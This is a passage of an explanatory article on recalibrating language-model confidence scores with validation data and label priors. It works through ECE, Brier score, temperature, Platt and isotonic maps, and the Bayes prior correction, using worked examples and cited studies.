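# Recalibrating language model probabilities with validation data and priors, and how the corrections transfer to new domains

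## What does recalibrating a language model's probabilities mean?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. When the model answers a question, people also use these probabilities to estimate how likely the answer is to be right, and to decide which answers a person should check or when a system should decline to answer. The probabilities are often inaccurate for this purpose. For example, a model may give its answers a probability of 90% but be right 70% of the time. Post-hoc recalibration adjusts the probabilities after training, without changing the model's weights, so that they better match how often the answers are right.

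### From logits to a confidence score

Suppose a model is asked "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?" and must choose one of four options by letter. The network's last layer outputs a raw score for every token, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function can turn the logits of just the four letters into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all four.

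| Option | Logit | *e* to the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Oxygen | 2 | 7.39 | 0.11 |
| B. Nitrogen | 4 | 54.60 | 0.83 |
| C. Carbon dioxide | 1 | 2.72 | 0.04 |
| D. Argon | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The model's answer is B, and its confidence is 0.83. Confidence here means the probability a model assigns to its own answer being right.

When the whole answer fits in one token, that token's probability can serve as the confidence score. There are three other ways to get a score. In a True/False check, usually written P(True), the user shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and takes the probability of the token "True". Another way is to sample many answers and measure how often they agree. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same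 meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer, and used the share of the largest group as the confidence. The user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100%.

These scores can differ considerably for the same answer, and even a single method's score can change with the prompt. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed identical answers in either the model's turn of a conversation or the user's. Across six open-weight models, P(True) averaged 16 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, and stated percentages averaged 18 points higher. A correction fitted to one kind of score under one prompt therefore can't be assumed to work for a different score or prompt.

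Which scores a developer can get depends on the provider. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide all four. Commercial services are more restrictive, and Google has reduced access. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced token log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI service. In August 2026, a developer, J_Kvt, asked about their absence on Google's forum in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and was told that models in the 3.X series intentionally no longer return them.

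As of late November 2026, access to log-probabilities from OpenAI's models depends on a setting called reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless that setting is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so this method can't be used with them. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's service call Claude models. The layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always returns the field empty.

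For models closed in this way, developers can still sample answers or ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Sampling is expensive because Anthropic's layer returns one answer per request, so 50 samples take 50 requests. Developers can also approximate a True/False check by asking the question repeatedly and counting how often the model answers "True".

### Calibration and how to score it

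A model is calibrated on a dataset when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The same model can be calibrated on trivia and overconfident on algebra, so the data used to fit a correction matters.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

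ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of bin − average confidence of bin|

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both. Here are ten invented answers:

| Answer | Confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
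| 2 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.7 | right | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.7 | wrong | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.7 | wrong | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.4 | wrong | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.4 | wrong | 0.16 |

At 0.9 confidence, four of five answers are right, a gap of 0.10. At 0.7, one of three is right, a gap of 0.37. At 0.4, neither of the two answers is right, a gap of 0.40. The ECE is the average of these gaps weighted by group size, or 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.37 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.24. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The squared differences for the ten answers add up to 2.24, so the Brier score is 0.224.

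Replacing the model's confidence in every answer with 0.5, the average accuracy, lowers the ECE from 0.24 to zero, because all the answers now form one group whose confidence equals its accuracy. But the confidence no longer distinguishes answer 1 from answer 10, and the Brier score worsens from 0.224 to 0.25. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifier uncertainty, uses the same replacement to show that a method can reduce ECE to zero while discarding the information about individual answers.

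The trick fails under the Brier score because the score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. If an answer has a true chance *q* of being right and the model assigns it probability *p*, the expected squared difference is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The term that depends on *p* is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

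Log loss is also strictly proper, according to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021). It is the average of −ln(probability given to what actually happened), and it penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. A wrong answer has a loss of 2.3 at 0.9 confidence and 4.6 at 0.99. At a confidence of exactly 1 the loss is infinite, so evaluators usually cap it. For example, *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (2026) keeps all probabilities at least 10⁻¹² away from 0 and 1, which limits the loss on any one answer to about 27.6.

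AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. The ten answers form 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 21 of them, counting ties as half, so the AUROC is 0.84.

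| Confidence given to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the model gave it | 0.24 | 0.224 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0 | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Each group's own accuracy | 0 | 0.147 | 0.44 | 0.84 |

The last row shows a good recalibration. It replaces 0.9 with 0.8, 0.7 with 0.33 and 0.4 with 0, which removes the miscalibration and keeps the ranking. Its ECE is the same as that of the useless row above it.

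*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) concludes from cases like this that calibration metrics should play no part in comparing systems or in deciding whether one is safe to use, and that proper scoring rules should be used instead. This seems right for comparisons. ECE is still useful for diagnosis, because it indicates whether there is a gap between confidence and accuracy that a correction could close. But the ECE value also depends on how the evaluator chooses the bins, and a drop in ECE with no drop in Brier score or log loss is weak evidence that a correction helped.

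### What validation data can supply

The corrections in the last row of the table were bound to look good, because they were fitted to the same ten answers used to score them. They also assign 0% to any future answer at 0.4 confidence, based on only two examples. A sound correction has to be fitted to validation data, meaning labelled examples kept out of training, before it is used on other questions.

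Such examples show how confidence relates to accuracy, which is enough to fit a rescaling. The simplest kind, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one fitted number. Dividing the logits of the atmosphere question by 2 lowers the confidence in nitrogen from 0.83 to 0.58, but nitrogen is still the most likely answer.

They also show how common each answer is. A label prior is the probability of an answer before seeing the input. The term can mean either how much probability the model tends to put on a label whatever the question, for example by favouring option A, or how often that label is correct in the data. A correction for the label prior adjusts the model's probabilities for the mismatch between the two.

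Unlike temperature scaling, such an adjustment can change the model's answer. For example, a model might give option A a probability of 0.45, B 0.40, and the other two options 0.15 between them. If the model's average probability for A on the labelled examples is twice A's true frequency, the correction halves A's weight. Rescaling the four probabilities to sum to one then gives A 0.29 and B 0.52.

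Both corrections are useful only if they improve on the model's zero-shot, uncorrected probabilities, which are the ones it gives with no task examples in the prompt and no correction afterwards. This is usually not hard on data like the validation data, but it becomes difficult when the labelled examples come from a different domain.

The data a correction was fitted on is its source domain, and the data it is then used on is its target domain. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) changes only the questions between the two domains, keeping the same answering model, Qwen3-8B, and the same True/False confidence score. It applies a correction fitted on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, to MMLU-Pro or to one of two trivia collections.

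Transferring a correction is harmful if the corrected probabilities score worse on the target than the uncorrected ones. Whether this happens can depend on the direction of transfer. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports that corrections fitted on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, improved calibration on the harder set GSMHard, while corrections fitted on GSMHard generally made calibration on GSM8K worse.

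### Why the raw probabilities need correcting

Some models are calibrated to begin with, so their probabilities need no correction. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. The base models among them had only been through pre-training, the stage in which a network learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. When these models answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, nearly all were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters.

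Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the training loss. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions on which it has 70% confidence, moving some probability away from its top answer on those questions would lower its log loss, and pre-training repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce this loss. They prove that a model's top-answer confidence is perfectly calibrated on a dataset exactly when no remapping of that confidence would lower its loss there. The claim that pre-training finds such easy reductions is a conjecture, though the experiments support it.

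The proved half implies that if a model's confidence is already calibrated, remapping it with a borrowed correction cannot lower the log loss.

But most people use post-trained models, which developers have tuned from a base model to follow instructions and to produce answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Much of post-training doesn't minimise log loss on text, so the argument above no longer applies. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the change on MMLU. The table compares each base model with its post-trained version in the usual chat format.

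| Model | Accuracy, base → post-trained | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.07 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.06 → 0.11 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.17 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.11 → 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.06 → 0.42 | 0.20 → 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.14 → 0.24 |

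Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated. The Brier scores also rose, so the worse calibration isn't just an artifact of binning. ECE rose by an average of 0.158, mostly because of the tuning itself. The chat format accounts for about 0.03 of that rise.

Asking the post-trained models to state a number made calibration worse. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options in turn, Qwen3 30B had an ECE of 0.19 with the True/False check and 0.68 with stated percentages. Earlier work that they cite found that stated numbers were better calibrated than the True/False check for such models, so it is unclear which method is better. This matters most for closed models, where a stated number is often the easiest score to get.

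The kind of post-training affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from the Mistral 7B family. The base model was fairly well calibrated, as was a version tuned to imitate example answers, a form of training that still minimises log loss. A version further tuned by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better-rated of two answers, was not well calibrated.

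Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, can also harm calibration, sometimes in the opposite direction. On grade-school maths, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. The most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the next, so its share of the samples was lower than its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted poor calibration here, because their mechanism works only if the likely final answer is predictable from the question alone, before any reasoning. The evidence is mixed, though. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) found that models using chain-of-thought tended to be better calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found the clearest failures on maths, while Abbasli and colleagues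 tested general question answering, which may fully explain why their results differ.

Ordinary rescaling cannot repair some damage to a model's probabilities. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one 7-billion-parameter model in several ways and measured how sharply its next-token probabilities peaked just before it began to reason. They then checked whether this score ranked problems the model went on to solve above those it didn't. The original model had an average AUROC of 0.59 over four maths benchmarks. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, the average was 0.32, meaning that an unsolved problem scored higher than a solved one about two times in three. Some of these benchmarks are small, but on the largest, with 500 problems, the AUROC after reinforcement learning was even lower, at 0.26.

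A rescaling that keeps answers in the same order cannot fix this problem, because it leaves AUROC unchanged. Taking the score at a different point did help. Li and colleagues averaged the same measure over each finished chain of reasoning and let only the most confident tenth of the chains vote on the answer. The model trained by reinforcement learning then averaged 62.8% accuracy, compared with 57.4% when all the chains voted.

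## How is confidence rescaled with validation data?

A developer rescales a model's confidence by fitting a calibration map, a function that converts a raw score such as 0.95 into a corrected one such as 0.81. The simplest map has one adjustable number, while others have dozens. More adjustable numbers let a map correct more kinds of error, but fitting them reliably takes more labelled examples.

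### Fitting and testing a map

The developer first splits the labelled questions into validation data for fitting the map and a test set for checking it. Near-copies of a question should go in the same set, or the test set will partly repeat the validation data. In its language-model experiments, *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) keeps variants of the same MMLU question together. It also repeats the random split 100 times, with 1,024 questions for fitting each time, so the results don't depend on a single split.

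The calibration questions should also be new to the model. If it saw them in training, it may answer them more accurately than fresh questions, and the map will then return confidence that is too high. *Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) examines a related effect of such contamination on a method that fits a map to sampled answers and then trains the model to state the corrected confidence. On a model that had never seen the calibration questions, the method had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for a simpler baseline that corrected token probabilities. On a similar model that had trained on those questions, the baseline scored slightly higher, at 0.89 compared with 0.87.

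Next, the model answers every validation question, with the same prompt and kind of score as in later use. For each answer *i*, the developer records the score *c*ᵢ and the outcome *y*ᵢ, coded 1 or 0 as in the Brier score. Small choices at this stage can greatly change the fit. *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (Giovannotti and Gammerman, 2024) tested a range of temperatures on Llama 2 7B with yes/no questions. ECE was lowest at a temperature of about 1.8 when the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" came from a softmax over the whole vocabulary, but at about 33 when the softmax covered only those two tokens.

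Some maps also need the logit of every option, and rounded probabilities are a poor substitute. Khan and Misri (2026) found this in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* with Laya, a small classifier that reads a text and picks from a list of options. Their logs kept four decimals, so many probabilities were rounded to zero, which has no logarithm. The best temperature for 12-option questions ranged from 2.25 to 4.20, depending on the tiny value they used in place of zero.

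The developer then searches for the map *g* with the lowest log loss on the validation data:

L = −(1/n) Σ [ *y*ᵢ ln *g*(*c*ᵢ) + (1 − *y*ᵢ) ln(1 − *g*(*c*ᵢ)) ]

For a map that adjusts all the options together, the loss is log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the correct option). It is a natural choice because it is strictly proper. Some researchers instead choose the map with the lowest ECE, but the fit depends on how they draw the bins.

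The developer freezes the fitted map, applies it to the test set, and compares the Brier score and log loss with those of the uncorrected probabilities. The corrected probabilities usually stay calibrated on new data of the same kind. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), for example, reports that confidence stayed calibrated on test data after a fit on separate validation data. When labels are too scarce for a separate test set, the developer can use cross-fitting instead. This means dividing the examples into five parts, fitting the map on four, applying it to the fifth, and repeating until each part has been held out once. Every example then gets a corrected score from a map that was fitted without it.

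### The maps and their formulas

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that temperature scaling gives the same result whether it divides the logits *z* or the log-probabilities by T, which helps when a provider returns only log-probabilities. With log-probabilities, the calculation amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one.

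A True/False check or a stated percentage gives only one number, *c*, so the developer converts it to log-odds, ln(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)), also written logit(*c*), and divides by T. The function σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns the result back into a probability. For example, a confidence of 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1 and log-odds of 2.94. Setting T = 2 lowers the log-odds to 1.47 and the confidence to 0.81, while T = 0.5 raises them to 5.89 and 0.997.

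The two versions give different probabilities when there are more than two options. In the atmosphere question, where nitrogen had a probability of 0.83, halving all four logits lowers it to 0.58, while halving the log-odds lowers it to 0.69.

Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a slope *a* and adds an intercept *b*. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, this is the same as using a temperature of 2. If *b* is −2 instead, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.37. The intercept acts as a hidden prior because it shifts every score towards the model's accuracy on the validation data.

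| Map | Corrected confidence | Numbers fitted | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, one score | σ(logit(*c*) ÷ T) | 1 | Move a score across 0.5 |
| Temperature, all K options | softmax(*z* ÷ T) | 1 | Remove a lean towards one option |
| Platt | σ(*a* × logit(*c*) + *b*) | 2 | Correct one range of scores and leave the rest alone |
| Vector | softmax(*w*ₖ*z*ₖ + *b*ₖ) | 2K | Guarantee that the model's answer stays the same |
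| Histogram binning | Right answers in the bin ÷ all answers in the bin | One per bin | Tell apart answers in the same bin |
| Isotonic regression | The best-fitting step function that never decreases | One per step | Reverse a ranking that is upside down |

Vector scaling gives each option its own weight and intercept, so it can lower option A's probability when the model favours A too much, which temperature scaling can't do. Matrix scaling lets each option's new logit depend on all the old ones, which requires fitting K² + K numbers for K options. For 12 options, that is 156 numbers, compared with 24 for vector scaling.

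Both methods can change which option ranks first, which can raise or lower accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro prove that, among all maps that multiply the logits by a matrix and add intercepts, only temperature scaling keeps the top answer the same for every possible input. A more flexible map that never changes the top answer therefore has to be nonlinear.

Histogram binning and isotonic regression make no assumption about the shape of the error. Binning groups the validation answers by confidence and replaces each score with its group's accuracy. Isotonic regression also uses accuracy to choose the groups. Suppose 1 of 2 validation answers is correct at a confidence of 0.4, 1 of 3 at 0.7 and 4 of 5 at 0.9. Accuracy falls between 0.4 and 0.7, so the algorithm merges those two groups into one with 2 of 5 correct. The corrected scores are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. The algorithm repeats such merges until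 accuracy never falls as confidence rises. The result has the lowest log loss of any non-decreasing map on the validation data.

Isotonic regression and binning, which fit step functions, can use a confidence of exactly 100% directly. This is useful when confidence comes from stated percentages or sampled answers, where 100% is common. Temperature and Platt scaling need a cap because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. Khan and Misri cap scores at 0.9999, which limits the log-odds to 9.2.

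### Ranking and the limits of temperature

Applying a strictly increasing function *g* to confidence scores cannot change how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. AUROC depends only on how the scores compare with each other, and *g* preserves these comparisons because *g*(*c*ᵢ) > *g*(*c*ⱼ) exactly when *c*ᵢ > *c*ⱼ, and equal scores stay equal.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, considers what this means for a system that answers the questions on which the model is most confident and passes the rest to a person. Every cut-off on the corrected scores selects the same questions as some cut-off on the raw scores, so the correction can't reduce errors for the same number of answers. It does let the developer set the cut-off by the error rate it implies.

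Temperature scaling on a single score preserves the ranking, as does Platt scaling when the slope is positive. A negative slope reverses the ranking, which would turn the AUROC of 0.32 that one model had after reinforcement learning into 0.68. Isotonic regression can't reverse a ranking, and when given an inverted one, it tends to assign the same confidence to every example.

Temperature scaling on all the options is a partial exception. It keeps the model's answer to each question but can change how questions rank by confidence, because the corrected confidence also depends on how the model spread the remaining probability. Suppose the model gives its top option 0.60 on one question and splits the rest evenly over three others, while on another question it gives 0.55 to one option and 0.45 to a second. At T = 2, the 0.60 falls to 0.41 but the 0.55 falls only to 0.53, so the second question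 now has the higher confidence.

Temperature scaling has a more serious limit when applied to a single score, because it cannot bring a confidence above 0.5 down to 0.5 or lower. Such a confidence has positive log-odds, which stay positive when divided by the temperature T, however large T is. If all the scores start above 0.5 and the model is right less than half the time, ECE must therefore remain larger than 0.5 minus the accuracy.

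Under log loss, the fitted temperature T grows without limit when the log-odds of the wrong answers add up to at least as much as those of the right ones. For example, with three wrong answers and two right ones, all at 0.95, the totals are 8.8 and 5.9. The loss keeps falling as T grows, and every score approaches 0.5. A temperature applied to all K options can lower confidence further, towards 1/K, which is 0.25 in a four-option test.

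Shen found that this limit matters in practice. Shen asked eleven models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to state their confidence on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Shen fitted each map on 200 questions and searched for the T, up to 100, with the lowest ECE. T reached 100 in 8 of the 22 combinations of model and test.

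| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE, uncorrected | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| Gemma 3 1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.114 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 |

For the small Qwen model, the theoretical minimum ECE under any temperature is just over 0.276, and the fitted temperature reached 0.283. Platt scaling got far lower because its intercept can move scores across 0.5. Platt scaling reduced ECE in 21 of the 22 combinations. The exception was Qwen2.5 14B on ARC, which was already well calibrated and got slightly worse under all three maps.

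T can also go to the opposite extreme, zero. If the model answers every validation question correctly, each reduction in T raises the probability of the correct answers and lowers the loss, so the best T is zero and every answer gets a confidence of 100%. This is likely when an accurate model is tested on a small validation set. A model that is right 98% of the time has about a two in three chance of answering all 20 questions correctly in a set of 20.

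Mattei and Loureiro suggest either keeping T at 1 or above, so that the correction can never raise confidence, or smoothing the labels slightly, so that no answer counts as entirely certain. If the model makes at least one mistake, the best T is easy to find, because the loss is a convex function of 1/T with a single lowest point. Platt scaling fails in a similar way when a cut-off perfectly separates the right validation answers from the wrong ones, because the slope then grows without limit. Khan and Misri prevent this by limiting the size of each search step and weakly pulling the slope towards 1 and the intercept towards 0.

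### How many labels each map needs

A flexible map can fit random noise in a small validation set. If a bin's true accuracy is 80% and it holds ten answers, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 13 percentage points, compared with 4 points for 100 answers. With 100 labels spread over ten bins, a histogram therefore replaces the model's scores with ten rough estimates, while temperature scaling uses all 100 labels to estimate one number.

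Khan and Misri measured this on 1,065 questions for Laya. They grouped the questions into types by format and number of options, fitted a separate map to each type, and averaged ECE over the types. The table compares ECE on the questions used for fitting with ECE under cross-fitting, averaged over ten splits of the data. The last column gives the number of labels per type that each map needed to cut ECE by at least 35%.

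| Map | ECE on the fitting data | ECE on held-out questions | Labels needed per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.143 | 0.143 | – |
| Temperature | 0.074 | 0.078 | 10 |
| Platt | 0.035 | 0.046 | 20 |
| Histogram, up to 8 bins | 0.000 | 0.076 | 40 |
| Isotonic | 0.000 | 0.074 | 80 |

The histogram and isotonic maps seem perfect on the data used to fit them, because they return the accuracy of each group. On held-out questions they did no better than a temperature. The temperature was nearly as good with 10 labels as with 320, since more data adds little when fitting one number. Platt scaling overtook it at 40 labels. The tests used Laya, a 421-million-parameter classifier, and language models wrote and labelled the questions, so the exact counts may not apply to larger models. The order of the methods is what one would expect from the number of parameters each one fits.

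The results for language models are broadly similar. In the maths experiments in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, 50 examples were enough for isotonic regression and Platt scaling to reduce ECE substantially. Recalibration needed fewer examples on GSMHard than on the easier GSM8K, possibly because models make few mistakes on easy questions. At 95% accuracy, 50 labelled examples include only two or three wrong answers for fitting the recalibration map.

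The choice between the flexible maps and Platt scaling matters less with more data. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that, with its larger fitting sets, replacing Platt scaling with binning or isotonic regression changed ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03. Temperature scaling was generally ineffective in that study.

However, ECE makes the step functions look better than they are. Shen's models used about 20 different confidence levels on average, and isotonic regression merged these into about five. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments, mostly avoids this problem by scoring maps with proper scoring rules. It found that smooth maps with few parameters consistently beat the alternatives, and that binning often made predictions worse even as it lowered the usual calibration errors. Predictions got worse because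 binning discards differences between answers. This applies to language models too, although *CalArena* used tables and images rather than text.

For a single confidence score, Platt scaling is a sensible default once there are a few dozen labels, including some wrong answers. Its second parameter needs little extra data and allows scores to move across 0.5. Temperature scaling is better when there are very few labels, or when the developer has all the logits and wants to keep every answer unchanged. Isotonic regression needs hundreds of labels before its flexibility is likely to help.

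Developers who use isotonic regression can check how much it depends on sparse data. Giovannotti and Gammerman used a variant called a Venn–Abers predictor, which fits the map twice for each new question, once as if the correct answer were "no" and once as if it were "yes". This gives two probabilities of "yes", *p*₀ and *p*₁. A wide gap between them means that one extra label would change the map a lot. They combined the two into a single probability, *p*₁ ÷ (1 − *p*₀ + *p*₁). They fitted the predictor on a fifth of 12,697 yes/no questions, and its ECE on the rest stayed low for almost any starting temperature.

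### Results on data like the validation data

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) ran an early test on language models in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*. They fine-tuned UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 3 billion parameters, to score candidate answers better, then fitted a temperature on seven multiple-choice datasets. On those datasets, the temperature lowered ECE from 0.069 to 0.051 and left accuracy at 73.7%. A more flexible correction, which used decision trees and extra features such as the question's length, raised ECE to 0.074. On other datasets the temperature helped less, lowering ECE from 0.057 to 0.049. In their best combination of methods, the fitted temperature was 1.35, but 1.13 would have been best for the other datasets.

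*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test on MMMLU, a translated version of MMLU in 15 languages, and Belebele, a reading test in 122 language variants. Each prompt included eight worked examples. For each model, the researchers fitted one temperature and one isotonic map for all languages together, using 15,000 validation examples for MMMLU and 12,000 for Belebele. They scored both on separate questions and averaged the results over languages.

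| Model and test | ECE: none → temperature → isotonic | Brier score: none → temperature → isotonic |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B, MMMLU | 0.244 → 0.154 → 0.092 | 0.305 → 0.238 → 0.220 |
| Aya Expanse 8B, Belebele | 0.157 → 0.107 → 0.083 | 0.191 → 0.172 → 0.164 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMMLU | 0.224 → 0.234 → 0.202 | 0.230 → 0.226 → 0.226 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Belebele | 0.177 → 0.176 → 0.111 | 0.204 → 0.204 → 0.191 |

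Temperature scaling and isotonic regression both clearly improved Aya's calibration, and with 15,000 labels isotonic regression did better. Temperature scaling had almost no effect on Llama and slightly raised its ECE on MMMLU. More labels would not have helped, because temperature scaling fits only one parameter and needs far fewer than 15,000.

The difference arises because Aya was overconfident in every language, so lowering its confidence everywhere helped. Llama's errors varied by language, so no single temperature can correct them all. It was nearly calibrated in English, with an average confidence of 59% and an accuracy of 61%. In Japanese it was underconfident, with an average confidence of 24% and an accuracy of 43%, and in Yoruba it was slightly overconfident.

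Khan and Misri found the same problem with question types. Laya was overconfident on 12-option questions, which needed a temperature of 4.20, and underconfident on questions with three to five options, which needed 0.75. A single temperature of 2.43 for all questions raised overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173 and the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.219. Log loss fell from 0.694 to 0.660 because softening the overconfident 12-option answers reduced it more than softening the other answers increased it. With a separate temperature for each type, ECE fell to 0.039 and the Brier score to 0.169.

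Fitting separate maps leaves fewer labels for each one, which again favours simple maps. Zhou and colleagues averaged the probabilities from several of the model's layers, then also tried correcting each language separately, with about 1,000 validation examples per language. For Llama on MMMLU, averaging alone gave an ECE of 0.060 and a Brier score of 0.205. Adding a temperature for each language lowered the ECE to 0.043 and the Brier score to 0.197. Isotonic maps lowered the ECE further, to 0.031, but the Brier score rose back to 0.205 and AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.69.

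## How is a label prior estimated and applied?

Correcting for a label prior involves two separate operations. If a model that labels customer messages "urgent" or "routine" favours "urgent" regardless of content, the developer has to remove that bias. The developer also has to supply the true frequency of urgent messages if the model has no information about how rare they are.

Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, combine both operations in one formula:

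corrected probability of a label = δ × model's probability × (true frequency of the label ÷ model's lean towards it)

Dividing each label's probability by the model's lean toward that label and multiplying by the label's true frequency replaces the lean with the true frequency. The number δ then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the lean and the true frequency are equal for every label, the probabilities don't change.

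### The Bayes correction

The formula comes from Bayes' theorem, and Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive it for any classifier that outputs probabilities. Let *x* be the input and *y* the label. Under the old prior, the theorem gives:

p_old(*y* | *x*) = p(*x* | *y*) × p_old(*y*) ÷ p_old(*x*)

The derivation assumes label shift, so p(*x* | *y*), the chance of seeing this input among cases with label *y*, is the same under the new prior:

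p_new(*y* | *x*) = p(*x* | *y*) × p_new(*y*) ÷ p_new(*x*)

Solving the first equation for p(*x* | *y*) and substituting it into the second gives:

p_new(*y* | *x*) = p_old(*y* | *x*) × [p_new(*y*) ÷ p_old(*y*)] × [p_old(*x*) ÷ p_new(*x*)]

The last bracket is the same for every label, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The developer therefore only has to multiply each label's probability by the ratio of its new prior to its old prior, then divide each result by the total.

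For example, the model gives a message a 0.70 probability of being urgent under a 50/50 prior, but only 10% of messages are urgent.

| Label | Model's probability | New prior ÷ old prior | Product | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 0.70 | 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Routine | 0.30 | 0.90 ÷ 0.50 = 1.8 | 0.54 | 0.79 |

The decision changes from "urgent" to "routine" because the new prior favours "routine" by 9 to 1, which outweighs the message's 2.33 to 1 evidence for "urgent". With this prior, the model's original probability for "urgent" has to exceed 0.90 before the corrected one exceeds 0.5.

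Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves the two-label version and suggests using it when the base rate, meaning the share of positive cases, is not yet known. A developer can train a classifier on equal numbers of both labels and correct its outputs once the rate is known. Elkan stresses that the theorem applies to true probabilities. If the model's 0.70 is overconfident and should have been 0.60, the correction gives 0.21 instead of 0.14. It is therefore better to fix overconfidence before changing the prior.

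### A fitted intercept contains a base rate

For two labels, the Bayes correction is simple addition on the log-odds scale:

logit(p_new) = logit(p_old) + [logit(new base rate) − logit(old base rate)]

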